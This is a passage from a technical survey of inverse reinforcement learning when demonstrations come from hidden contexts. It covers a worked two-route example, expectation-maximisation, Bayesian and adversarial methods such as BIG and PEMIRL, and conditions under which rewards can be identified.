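After a left move, the next state reveals the context whatever the reward, but after a right move, only the action gives information about the context. If the learner starts with a reward of zero everywhere, it assigns a right move a probability of 0.5 in either context, so seeing one leaves the probability of "open" at its prior value of 0.10. Under the true reward, the expert goes right with probability 0.119 in the open context and 0.881 in the closed one, so a right move lowers the probability of "open" to 0.1 × 0.119/(0.1 × 0.119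 + 0.9 × 0.881) = 0.015. If an episode contained three such trips and the expert went right each time, the probability would fall to 0.0003.

In the first round, the learner assigns a tenth of the right trips to the open context. Left trips in the open context then make up 8.8 percent of all episodes and right trips 8.0 percent, which gives r₁ − r₂ = 0.5 × ln(0.088/0.080) = 0.045. The same calculation for the closed context gives r₁ − r₂ − R = −0.955, so R = 1.00. Under this reward, right trips are less likely in the open context, so the learner assigns more of them to the closed one.

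| Round | P(open) after a right move | r₁ − r₂ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.323 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.665 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.861 | 1.86 |
| Limit | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |

After the first round, an agent that can see the context would already choose the right route in both contexts, though only by a narrow margin in the open one. The values converge slowly, and r₁ − r₂ takes 28 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth. The starting point does not matter in this task because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the two choice probabilities and so has a single peak, though in other tasks it can have several.

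The limit can also be found directly. Trips that go left and reach the goal make up 0.088 of all episodes, and the route is open in 0.1 of all episodes, so the expert goes left in 88.1 percent of open episodes. The same division for closed episodes, 0.107/0.9, gives 11.9 percent. Both divisions require the learner to know P(open). The log-odds of these two probabilities, multiplied by α, give the same two equations that a learner with sorted episodes would have. The fit therefore recovers r₁ − r₂ = 1 and R = 2, and does so equally well at P(open) = 0.5, where the context-blind learner found no preference. The common level of r₁ and r₂ is still undetermined. A Gaussian prior centred on zero sets them to 0.5 and −0.5, which adds 0.5 to every route and doesn't change any decision.

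The learner can do this only if the record shows where the expert ended up after going left. If the record ended with the expert's choice at s₀, the sum over contexts would depend only on how often the expert goes left overall, and the learner would again have one equation for several unknowns.

### The same loop in econometrics

Econometricians have used this loop for years to study people who differ in ways the data do not record. Rawat and Rust showed that econometric models of dynamic discrete choice have the same exponential choice probabilities as IRL. Econometricians call a value of the hidden variable a "type". In *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2007), Arcidiacono and Miller let a person's type affect both the utility of each choice and the transitions. Their algorithm computes the probability that each person is of each type, uses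 those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the utilities, and updates the choice probabilities for each type. The type can also change over time, whereas a context is fixed by definition.

They also describe a version that estimates the types first and the utilities afterwards. It splits each person's likelihood into a part for outcomes and a part for choices, and replaces the choice part with weighted frequencies, meaning how often people of a given type make each choice in each state. The learner can then estimate the types without solving a planning problem. This works only if the outcomes depend on the type in a way that can be identified from the data. The two-route task meets that condition, since left trips have different outcomes in the two contexts. In simulations for the published version, *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2011),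 such algorithms gave precise estimates with little computation.

Computing time matters because a learner that does solve the planning problem must solve it for every type in every round. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, reduce this time by stopping the solver after a few steps. They prove that if the loop converges to an interior point, that point satisfies the model's equations and the gradient of its approximate likelihood is zero there. The point may still not be the best fit, so a learner should try several starting points.

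Chen and colleagues applied the method to household purchases of cola. A model with ten types took an average of 4.8 minutes to estimate. Leaving out the types understated households' price sensitivity by up to 85 percent and the compensation they would need for a soda tax by up to 90 percent. The types differ in their tastes but share the same transitions, so these figures show how much a hidden reward context can matter but are not evidence about dynamics contexts.

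### Contextual successor features

Vuorio and colleagues add the loop to Bayesian IRL. Their method, BIG ("Bayesian solution to the Imitation Gap"), has a later stage for acting without knowing the context, but the reward inference can be understood separately.

BIG assumes that the reward is linear in known features, r(s, a) = ν(s, a)ᵀω. The contextual successor feature of an action is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking it in context θ and then following a policy π:

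Ψ(s, a, θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ν(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, θ]

The long-run value is then Q(s, a, θ, ω) = Ψ(s, a, θ)ᵀω. The context θ appears only in Ψ, and the reward parameters ω are a separate factor. In the two-route task, let the three features count visits to s₁, s₂ and s₃. Going left has successor features (1, 0, 1) in the open context and (1, 0, 0) in the closed one, and going right has (0, 1, 1) in both. Multiplying these by the true ω = (0, −1, 2) gives the earlier values of 2, 0 and 1, respectively.

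Vuorio and colleagues present this as a way to avoid solving the Bellman equation again whenever ω changes. This holds only for a fixed policy, because a new ω can change which policy is best and therefore change the successor features. (Chen and colleagues use a similar decomposition when utility is linear, and recompute its components as the choice probabilities change.) BIG therefore alternates between learning Ψ and learning ω. It updates Ψ on expert demonstrations, using the expert's actual next actions, and on simulated trajectories, using the actions that look best under the current ω. The reward has a smaller learning rate than the successor features, so that Ψ can adjust as ω changes.

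### From the likelihood to a distribution over rewards

With Ψ(s, a, θ)ᵀω in place of Q, the logarithm of a Boltzmann choice probability has a simple gradient:

(1/α) [Ψ(s, a, θ) − Σ_b P(b | s, θ, ω) Ψ(s, b, θ)]

The bracket is the difference between the features that follow the expert's action and the average features under the model. For a right move in the two-route task, with all rewards at zero, this difference is (−0.5, 0.5, 0) in the open context and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the closed one. The posterior probabilities are 0.1 for the open context and 0.9 for the closed one, so the weighted average of the two differences is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.45).

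BIG adds a Gaussian prior over ω with mean ω₀ and variance σ₀². As in Bayesian logistic regression, the resulting posterior has no closed form, so Vuorio and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. They find the peak by sampling a demonstration i and one of its steps j, and updating

ω ← ω + η { N Hᵢ E_θ[Ψ(sⱼ, aⱼ, θ) − Σ_b P(b | sⱼ, θ, ω) Ψ(sⱼ, b, θ)] − (ω − ω₀)/ς₀² }

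Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of demonstrations and Hᵢ is the length of the sampled demonstration, so N Hᵢ scales a single step up to the whole dataset. The expectation E_θ is over the context posterior p(θ | τᵢ, ω). The last term pulls ω towards the prior, with ς₀² = σ₀²/α because the update multiplies the whole gradient by α. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states this rule for a single context θᵢ and omits the expectation, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

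A learner that takes small steps should not stop early. At P(open) = 0.1, its first step from zero, averaged over all demonstrations and divided by the learning rate, is (−0.30, 0.30, 0.31), compared with (−0.30, 0.30, 0.27) for the context-blind learner. Both steps lower r₁ and raise r₂ when they should do the reverse, and the inferred contexts correct this only as the reward estimate develops.

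The covariance of the Gaussian comes from the curvature of the log-posterior at its peak ω*:

Σ = [−∇² log p(ω* | D)]⁻¹

where D is the set of demonstrations. The theorem prints the Hessian ∇² log p itself as the covariance, but a Hessian at a peak has no positive eigenvalues and a covariance has no negative ones, so the standard form above must be what the paper intends. A sharper peak gives a smaller covariance.

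Uncertainty about the contexts flattens the peak. For one trajectory, with both averages taken under the context posterior,

−∇² log P(τ | ω) = E_θ[−∇² log P(τ | θ, ω)] − Cov_θ[∇ log P(τ | θ, ω)]

Computing the curvature as if the contexts were known leaves out the second term and understates the uncertainty. In the two-route task at P(open) = 0.1, the standard error of r₁ − r₂ after 10,000 episodes is about 0.13, compared with 0.05 if the contexts had been recorded. The covariance also describes only one peak, so it can miss other rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well.

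### What the temperature does

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the role of α with two contexts that swap which of two actions leads to a good state. The reward starts at zero for both states, and the first update raises it for the good state and lowers it for the bad one. If α is close to zero, this small difference is enough to make the modelled expert choose the good state every time, and later updates only pull the reward back towards the prior. If α is very large, the modelled expert keeps choosing almost at random, so the updates keep widening the gap between the two rewards.

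In the two-route task, with plenty of data, the learned rewards are proportional to the temperature α that the learner assumes. The expert's true α is 0.5. A learner that assumes 0.25 finds r₁ − r₂ = 0.5 and R = 1, and one that assumes 1 finds r₁ − r₂ = 2 and R = 4. The learners all reproduce the same choice probabilities, so they infer the same contexts and best routes.

The expert's true temperature determines how much an action reveals about the context. With the true rewards, the probability of "open" after a right move is about 0.000005 at α = 0.1, but 0.063 at α = 2, not far below the prior.

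### Approximating the context posterior

With two contexts, the learner can compute the posterior exactly. With continuous contexts, such as the friction of a road surface, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. BIG's appendix proposes variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution q(θ) by maximising

E_q[log p(τ, θ | ω) − log q(θ)] = log P(τ | ω) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | τ, ω))

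The KL term measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so raising the left-hand side either improves the fit or brings q closer to the posterior. In practice, a neural network called an encoder produces q from the trajectory.

Vuorio and colleagues' encoder objective includes the prior and the transition probabilities, but no choice probabilities. This is enough for simulated trajectories, because the simulated agent cannot see θ and its actions depend only on what it has observed. But an expert's actions depend on θ, so they are evidence about it, and an encoder trained this way would not use that evidence.

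In the two-route task, such an encoder would leave the probability of "open" at 0.10 after every right move. The loop would stop after its first round, with r₁ − r₂ = 0.045 and R = 1.00. The learner would rank the states correctly but infer that the expert barely cared about avoiding s₂. An encoder for expert demonstrations therefore needs the choice probabilities in its objective and needs retraining as the reward changes.

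### An experiment with the s₁ route usually closed

Vuorio and colleagues tested whether inferring the context matters in a looping version of the two-route task. The expert goes from s₀ through s₁ or s₂ to s₃, which has reward 2, and returns to s₀ through s₄ or s₅. It prefers s₁ because s₂ has reward −1. The route through s₁ is closed with probability 0.9.

They learned one reward with latent inference and one without, and trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, on each. They then measured the agents' true returns over 100-step trajectories, averaged across 8 random seeds. The agent trained on the reward from latent inference matched an agent trained on the true reward, while the agent trained on the reward learned without it did worse.

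The learned rewards explain the difference. With latent inference, the rewards of s₁, s₂ and s₃ were in the correct order. Without it, s₁ and s₂ had about the same reward, and the agent did not take the s₁ route even when it was open. The context-blind solution of the two-route task gives s₂ a higher reward than s₁, but roughly equal rewards also remove the incentive to try the left route.

The average return understates this failure. Suppose that s₄ and s₅ have no reward and that a closed s₁ leads back to s₀. An agent that always takes s₂ earns about 25 in 100 steps. An agent that tries s₁ once and remembers the result earns about 50 when the route is open and slightly less than 25 when it is closed, for an average of about 27. A context-blind reward would lower the return by only about 2 points on average, but by half whenever the route is open.

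The experiment is good evidence that contexts help when the learner has reliable information about them. It provides little evidence about how well a learner can infer them, because Vuorio and colleagues supplied the true context posterior in all their experiments. They acknowledge that scaling the method up would require learning an approximate posterior. They also conclude that latent inference is "necessary to learn the correct rewards in a general CMDP" (a contextual MDP), but one small environment can't establish that. In the two-route task, knowing that the goal is worth more than 0.79 was enough to correct the context-blind agent's routes.

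Assuming linear rewards is a minor restriction in such small tasks, where each state can have its own feature. In larger tasks, the known features may not be enough to represent the expert's reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) learns the features along with the policy, on the hypothesis that features which distinguish many behaviours can also represent the expert's reward. It reports experimental support for this, but it matches a single expert's successor features and does not infer a hidden context.

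### Learning the posterior instead of supplying it

Several later methods learn to infer a hidden variable from a trajectory, but they address somewhat different problems. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an encoder on demonstrations from an industrial process with several operating modes, then feeds the inferred mode into both the policy and the reward. Because the reward depends on the mode, this design doesn't prevent the learned reward from differing between modes that differ only in their dynamics. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, had earlier inferred such a variable from unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks, and *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) evaluates the approach on Arctic shipping.

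*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a pure dynamics context. Its encoder must account for many transitions from the same trajectory with one latent value, so the value has to capture whatever condition they share. The robot uses this value to improve its policy and does not infer anyone's reward. The encoder relies on transitions, so applying it to expert demonstrations would raise the same problem as BIG's variational objective.

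*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) learns rewards and represents the dynamics and the goal separately so that the learner can combine them in new ways. But the environments supply labels for both the dynamics and the goal, so the learner does not have to infer the context.

The form of the approximate posterior can also be a problem. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) points out that encoders with a Gaussian prior tend to put probability on values between two distinct contexts. In the two-route task, such an intermediate context could represent a left route that works half the time. A learner that computed long-run values for this route would again be averaging the dynamics, despite having a context encoder.

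## When the context changes the reward itself

In the two-route task, a left turn that ended at s₁ proved that the route was closed. The learner has no such evidence when the demonstrators share one environment but want different things. An ambulance and a bus respond to the same road in the same way, so the learner has to tell their drivers apart by their choices.

The context posterior shows the same thing. With a reward context, the transition probabilities are equal for every θ, so they cancel and leave

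p(θ | τ) ∝ p(θ) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

The output changes as well. Instead of one set of reward parameters ω, the learner now needs a family of rewards r(s, a, θ), and what one context's demonstrations reveal about another's reward depends on how the method ties the family together. (People who judge a language model's answers by different standards pose a similar problem, with comparisons in place of trajectories.)

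### Two kinds of driver on the same routes

Suppose both routes in the two-route task are always open. One driver in ten has the original rewards, 0 for s₁ and −1 for s₂. The others have these two rewards reversed, and everyone values the goal at 2. At α = 0.5, drivers in the minority go left with probability 0.881 and those in the majority with probability 0.119. The open and closed contexts produced the same probabilities, so the pooled share of left turns is again 0.195. A context-blind learner infers r₁ − r₂ = −0.708 and therefore favors the route through s₂, which is right for the majority but wrong for the minority.

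If each episode contains one trip, latent inference cannot do better. A single kind of driver who goes left 19.5 percent of the time fits the data perfectly, and so do many mixtures. The learner needs to see the same driver choose more than once. With three trips per episode, the two explanations come apart:

| Left turns in three trips | Share of episodes | Share if all drivers were alike | P(original rewards) |
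|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.615 | 0.521 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.379 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.978 |

Three left turns in a row occur more than nine times as often as they would if all drivers were alike. Most episodes clearly indicate one kind of driver, but after two left turns and one right turn, the kinds are almost equally likely.

The goal's value R cannot be inferred in this version, however many trips are recorded. Both routes lead to the goal, so R adds the same amount to each and does not affect any choice. In the earlier version, R could be inferred from the closed route, because there the expert gave up the goal by going left. Variation in the dynamics can therefore reveal parts of a reward that variation in taste does not.

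### Clustering demonstrations by reward

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babes, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced the basic method. It assumes that K rewards produced the demonstrations, and uses the same expectation-maximisation loop that handled dynamics contexts. The posterior now gives the probability that each reward produced a given demonstration, and every round refits each reward and updates its share of the data. Each cluster of demonstrations has its own reward, but all clusters share the same transitions, so the learner has to solve K planning problems whenever it updates the rewards.

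When the context changes the reward, the learner has to start the two clusters with different rewards. If they start with the same reward, they explain every demonstration equally well, so each episode gets the same cluster probabilities, both refits return the pooled answer of −0.708, and the loop stops. The learner could start from a reward of zero with a dynamics context because the outcomes of left turns already separated the contexts.

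The researcher also has to choose K, the number of clusters. With too few clusters, at least one must average over demonstrators with different aims, while too many can separate demonstrators of the same kind because of chance differences in their behaviour.

### An unknown number of rewards

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the need to fix K by combining Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of dividing data into clusters. Under this prior, a demonstration joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already in it, and starts a new cluster with probability proportional to a constant κ. With κ = 1, after 100 demonstrations, the next one starts a new cluster with prior probability 1/101.

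The data then modify these probabilities. A demonstration is more likely to join a cluster whose reward explains its actions well, and more likely to start a new cluster if no existing reward does. Choi and Kim's algorithm alternates between reassigning demonstrations and sampling a new reward for each cluster, using the gradient of the posterior to propose plausible rewards. It produces a distribution over the number of clusters and their rewards.

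The number of clusters still depends on the prior. With κ = 1, the prior expects about 7.5 clusters among 1,000 demonstrations, and this number grows slowly with the size of the dataset. Interpreting the number of clusters as a count of the kinds of people in the data therefore requires checking how it changes with κ.

Both methods treat the rewards as separate. If demonstrators head for a hundred places in a maze, the learner must fit a hundred rewards, even though they all have the form "get close to this point". A demonstration with a new destination belongs to no existing cluster, so the learner has to infer its reward from that one trajectory.

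### One network for a family of rewards

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), which replaces the list of clusters with a code that can vary continuously. "Meta" refers to learning from many tasks to learn a new one quickly. The training data are unlabelled demonstrations from tasks that share their transitions but differ in their rewards. From one demonstration of a new task, the trained system should produce that task's reward.

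PEMIRL trains three networks:

- an inference network q(θ | τ), which takes a trajectory and gives a distribution over contexts
- a reward network f(s, a, θ)
- a policy π(a | s, θ), which acts on the reward for the context it receives

The learner draws a demonstration, samples a context from q, and gives that context to the other two networks. This doesn't require grouping the demonstrations or knowing how common each task is.

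Maximum-entropy IRL would make the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Turning this into an actual probability requires a sum over every possible trajectory, which is intractable for a robot with continuous movements. PEMIRL avoids the sum with adversarial IRL (AIRL), an earlier method that trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's. With the context added, the classifier is

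D(s, a, θ) = exp(f(s, a, θ)) / [exp(f(s, a, θ)) + π(a | s, θ)]

D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. Training the classifier adjusts only f. The policy is then trained to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. This objective balances high reward against randomness in the actions, as a maximum-entropy expert with temperature 1 would. As the policy improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, and f becomes more accurate.

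In the experiments, f has the form r(s, θ) + γh(s′, θ) − h(s, θ). The two terms in h are potential-based shaping. The network can put shaping that helps it classify into these terms instead of r, so r can stay closer to the goal itself.

### Why the mutual-information term is needed

These parts alone don't force the reward to depend on θ. The classifier evaluates single actions, so if it ignores the context, it can't distinguish the pooled drivers from a policy that also goes left on 19.5 percent of all trips. Training could therefore converge to a solution in which the other networks ignore the inference network's output. PEMIRL would then amount to AIRL on pooled demonstrations.

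Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between the context and the trajectories that the learned reward produces:

I(θ; τ) = E[log p(θ | τ) − log p(θ)]

The mutual information between a trajectory and the context θ measures how much the trajectory reveals about θ. It is zero if the reward does not depend on θ. If two equally common kinds of driver go left with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, one trip gives 0.47 bits of information about the kind of driver, out of a possible 1.

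The learner cannot compute the true posterior p(θ | τ), so it substitutes the inference network and maximises

L_info = E[log q(θ | τ)]

where τ is a trajectory that the policy produced in context θ. Apart from a constant that depends on how varied the contexts are, L_info is a lower bound on the mutual information. It trains two networks at once. The inference network learns to recover the context from the policy's behaviour. The reward network raises the reward of trajectories from which q recovers the context better than average, and so makes behaviour in different contexts easier to distinguish.

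The full objective is

min over π, max over f and q, of E_expert[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] + L_info

In each round, the learner infers contexts from a batch of demonstrations, runs the policy with each context fixed for a whole episode, and updates the three networks in turn. Yu and colleagues prove that a fully trained policy produces the trajectory distribution the derivation needs, but only for deterministic transitions.

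The extra term has a drawback that Yu and colleagues do not discuss. They derive the objective from a constrained problem in which the learned behaviour must match the expert's exactly, and then fix the constraints' weights at 1. Exact matching becomes one aim among several, so the learner can score higher on the objective by making contexts more distinct than they are. This can happen even if the learner knows which demonstrations came from which kind of driver. If the two kinds are equally common and each episode is one trip, maximising the fit plus L_info at full weight would put the difference between s₁ and s₂ at 1.80, when the true value is 1. At a weight of 0.1, which Yu and colleagues used in all their experiments, the estimate would be 1.10. Both estimates still rank the routes correctly.

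### PEMIRL's results in 2019

The experiments used four simulated tasks. A point had to move around a barrier to a goal, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm had to sweep an object to a target, and another had to push a mug. The ant had only these two tasks, and the sweeping and pushing domains each had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. For each test task, the learner saw one demonstration and then acted. The scores are true returns, averaged over five runs:

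| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL, no context | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |

Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL are imitation methods that also infer a context from the demonstration. Both did about as well as PEMIRL in the point maze and the pusher, and Meta-InfoGAIL also did about as well with the ant. If the new task takes place in the training environment, copying the right behaviour is often enough, and a learned reward adds little.

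The next test changed the environment after the demonstration. In the maze, Yu and colleagues moved the barrier to the other side, so that the demonstrated path no longer reached the goal. They also disabled and shortened the ant's two front legs. They then trained a new policy in the changed environment on each learned reward:

| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |
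| New policy on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy on Meta-InfoGAIL's signal | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL's old policy, no retraining | −28.93 | −46.77 |

PEMIRL's own policy failed along with the others, and only retraining on the reward it had learned succeeded. This is good evidence that the reward captured the goal and not just the demonstrated route. Retraining took 5.4 million simulation steps in the maze and 18 million with the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million for an agent trained on the true reward.

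Removing the mutual-information term lowered the maze score from −14.13 to −39.24. The full method scores −9.04 in the main results on what appears to be the same test, and the paper does not explain the difference. The drop is large from either starting score. The term is meant to keep the networks from ignoring the context, but if they had simply ignored it, the score should have been close to AIRL's −29.07. It may be lower than that because a reward that depends on the context in the wrong way is worse than one that doesn't depend on it at all.

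The number of dimensions in the code mattered less. Codes with one, three and five dimensions scored −10.58, −14.13 and −15.41, so one did best, although Yu and colleagues give the true number as three. With random noise in the point's movement, which the proof does not cover, PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL scored −30.58.

### Hidden types in a population

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies PEMIRL's design to large populations whose members affect one another, such as taxi drivers competing for passengers. It models them as a mean-field game, which simplifies the problem by having each agent respond to the distribution of the whole population instead of to each other agent individually. The hidden context is a discrete type, which an inference network infers from one agent's trajectory.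 The reward depends on the type, the state, the action and the population.

The population's distribution also differs by type, so the learner has to estimate one for each type while still uncertain which trajectories belong to it. The learner counts how often trajectories visit each state, weighting each trajectory by the probability that it belongs to the type. These weighted counts must be divided by the type's overall share to form a distribution, but the printed formula omits this division.

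Chen and colleagues compared their method with two context-free methods in simulations of virus infection, malware spread and investment in product quality. Across ten runs, their method's policies stayed close to the experts', while those of both context-free methods deviated widely. The fairer comparison is with the adversarial method, which is for the same kind of game, because the other method assumes that the agents cooperate, which was false here.

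They also fitted a model with two driver types to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York. Compared with an earlier model's policy, its policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4 percent and served 0.4 to 0.7 percent fewer passengers. But the profits were calculated with the type-dependent profit function that the new method learned, which favours its own policy. They assumed two types and did not fit the taxi data with one type for comparison.

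### Operating modes in a chemical plant

*Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses almost the same objective as PEMIRL. Its encoder infers a plant's operating mode from measurements and control actions. Each of the two case studies used 2,112 simulated trajectories, shuffled together without labels. In the plots, the learned controllers follow the experts' behaviour in both modes, with a small temperature error in one case. The paper does not compare them with a controller that lacks the mode variable.

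Neither case tests the inference of a hidden reward very well. In the first, a bioreactor, the modes differ in how strongly an inflow reduces the product. Both modes have the same reward, the final product concentration minus a penalty for abrupt control changes. The mode therefore changes the dynamics, although the method assumes that transitions do not depend on the mode.

In the second case, a reactor has to move from 88 °C to either 90 °C or 86 °C, so the context does change the reward. But the controller's inputs include both the temperature and its distance from the target, and adding the two gives the target. The context is therefore not really hidden, because a network without a context variable could calculate the target at every step.

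### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

A single code can be a problem when both kinds of context may vary, as the bioreactor example shows. ConTraIRL, the 2026 method by Gui and colleagues, has one encoder for the dynamics and another for the goal. Training pulls together the dynamics codes of states that share their dynamics but not their goal, and the goal codes of states that share their goal but not their dynamics. It compares only states from the same phase of the behaviour, such as standing up or running. The reward for a state is its similarity to experts with the same dynamics plus its similarity to experts with the same goal.

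Gui and colleagues tested their method on combinations missing from the full demonstrations. For example, a simulated cheetah that could use only its front leg had to walk forwards, after demonstrations that included this disability and this goal but never together. On four simulated bodies, the resulting policies earned 93 to 97 percent of the expert's return. Replacing the two encoders with one reduced the return from 93 to 27 percent with the ant, and from about 95 to just under 60 percent with the cheetah and a two-legged walker.

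The two codes mattered because the goals varied. When only the dynamics changed, an earlier method with one shared representation did equally well, at 96 to 98 percent.

Every rival method received the same dynamics, goal and phase labels as ConTraIRL, so the comparison doesn't show how a model without a context would perform. ConTraIRL also receives a fifth of the states from one expert trajectory in each new combination. With a tenth, the cheetah's return fell to 53 percent of the expert's, and with none it fell to 4 percent. The learned reward includes similarity to experts with the same dynamics, so it can change with the dynamics even when the expert's goal does not.

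### Clusters without names

When a learner recovers two kinds of driver, which one is called "type 1" is arbitrary, because swapping the two rewards along with their shares leaves the likelihood unchanged. With a continuous code such as PEMIRL's, any reversible change of coordinates also leaves the likelihood unchanged if the networks change to match.

This is harmless when the learner infers a context from a new demonstration and passes it to the reward network, since both use the same coordinates. It causes problems when someone combines results from several fits. If a sampler like Choi and Kim's swaps the labels halfway through a run, the average reward for "cluster 1" in the two-route task will mix r₁ − r₂ = 1 with r₁ − r₂ = −1, and the driver will appear to have no preference.

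A learner needs outside information to tell what each cluster means. In one test, Gui and colleagues discarded the dynamics labels and recovered them by clustering joint positions, with the number of clusters given. They then ran random actions in each known environment and matched the resulting states to the clusters to learn which cluster belonged to which disability. The final labels were 95.6 percent accurate. A learner cannot do the same for tastes, because it cannot set an environment to a given taste.

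### Dynamics and skill that look like taste

The drivers in this section who dislike s₁ make the same choices as the earlier drivers whose left route was closed. If a learner assumes that both routes always reach the goal and uses only choices, it will attribute the earlier drivers' behavior to a dislike of s₁ and learn r₁ − r₂ = −1. Data on where left turns ended would reveal the mistake, but only if the learner checked its assumed transitions against them. PEMIRL's inference network receives whole trajectories, so a difference in outcomes can change the inferred reward as though the drivers' goals differed.

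Differences in skill can cause a similar error. Suppose two drivers both have the original rewards, but one chooses with temperature 0.5 and a more careless one chooses with temperature 2. They go left with probabilities 0.881 and 0.622. A learner that assumes α = 0.5 for both estimates r₁ − r₂ as 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the careless driver seems to care only a quarter as much about avoiding s₂.

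Separate codes reduce such mixing but do not remove it. Gui and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the labels from ConTraIRL's codes. Classifiers given the dynamics code identified the goal 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and those given the goal code identified the dynamics 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Accuracy was much higher when each code was used to predict its own label, at 94.8 and 97.1 percent. They attribute the remaining mixing mainly to a training loss that allows some similarity between unlike pairs. Without labels, a learner would have less information for separating the goal from the dynamics.

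### Benchmarks whose tasks differ by construction

In PEMIRL's maze, the designers gave each task its own goal. A learner with no context cannot know where to go, however large its networks are, so its poor score is little evidence about the method. The comparison shows that a latent code can represent a goal, but not whether demonstrations collected in ordinary life differ enough to need one. The mean-field simulations also leave that question open, because Chen and colleagues wrote a different reward for each type. The later test of PEMIRL on Arctic shipping addresses the question.

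Inferring a context may not help even when the tasks differ. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, with few demonstrations of the target task and many of related ones. PEMIRL succeeded in 11.0 percent of attempts on average, compared with 26.1 percent for AIRL trained on demonstrations from several tasks. PEMIRL did better on only one task, opening a drawer. Liu and Zhang attribute this to training across many tasks within a fixed budget when only one task is evaluated. Another possible cause is that seven of the nine tasks come from a benchmark in which each task has its own dynamics, whereas PEMIRL assumes that all tasks share dynamics.

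Liu and Zhang's own method reached 81.2 percent without a latent code. Its classifier takes a demonstration of the task directly as input and predicts whether a given state and action fit it. A second part of the reward guides the agent back when it strays from states the expert visited. However, Liu and Zhang trained the classifier using labels identifying which demonstrations belong to the same task, and PEMIRL was designed to work without such labels.

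## What demonstrations can and cannot identify

In the two-route task, latent inference recovered R and the difference between r₁ and r₂ because the learner knew P(open) and could see where left turns ended. Without such information, even unlimited data may not determine the reward. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, up to changes that never alter the best policy.

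### Two experts in known environments

When the learner knows which context each demonstration came from, differences between contexts help. A single expert in a single environment leaves a lot undetermined. Take a maximum-causal-entropy expert with a known temperature α and policy π. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

explains the policy perfectly, and v is the expert's value function under that reward. The learner can therefore choose one number freely for every state. With v = 0, the reward is α log π(a | s), which only penalises each action for being rare. Rawat and Rust use this example to show how little a perfect fit proves. Econometricians often remove the freedom by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but its predictions for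 a changed environment can fail.

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can take the place of this assumption. Each expert's policy gives an expression for r(s, a), and the two must agree for every state and action:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ_s′ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = α log π₂(a | s) − α log π₁(a | s)

This is a linear system with |S||A| equations and 2|S| unknowns, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the experts fix the reward up to an added constant if and only if

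rank of the rows [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)], stacked over all actions a, = 2|S| − 1

where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the two environments' transition matrices for action a. The rank can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had given an equivalent condition in 2021, but it was hard to check in practice. The rank condition needs only the transition matrices and discounts, so a researcher can check it before collecting any demonstrations.

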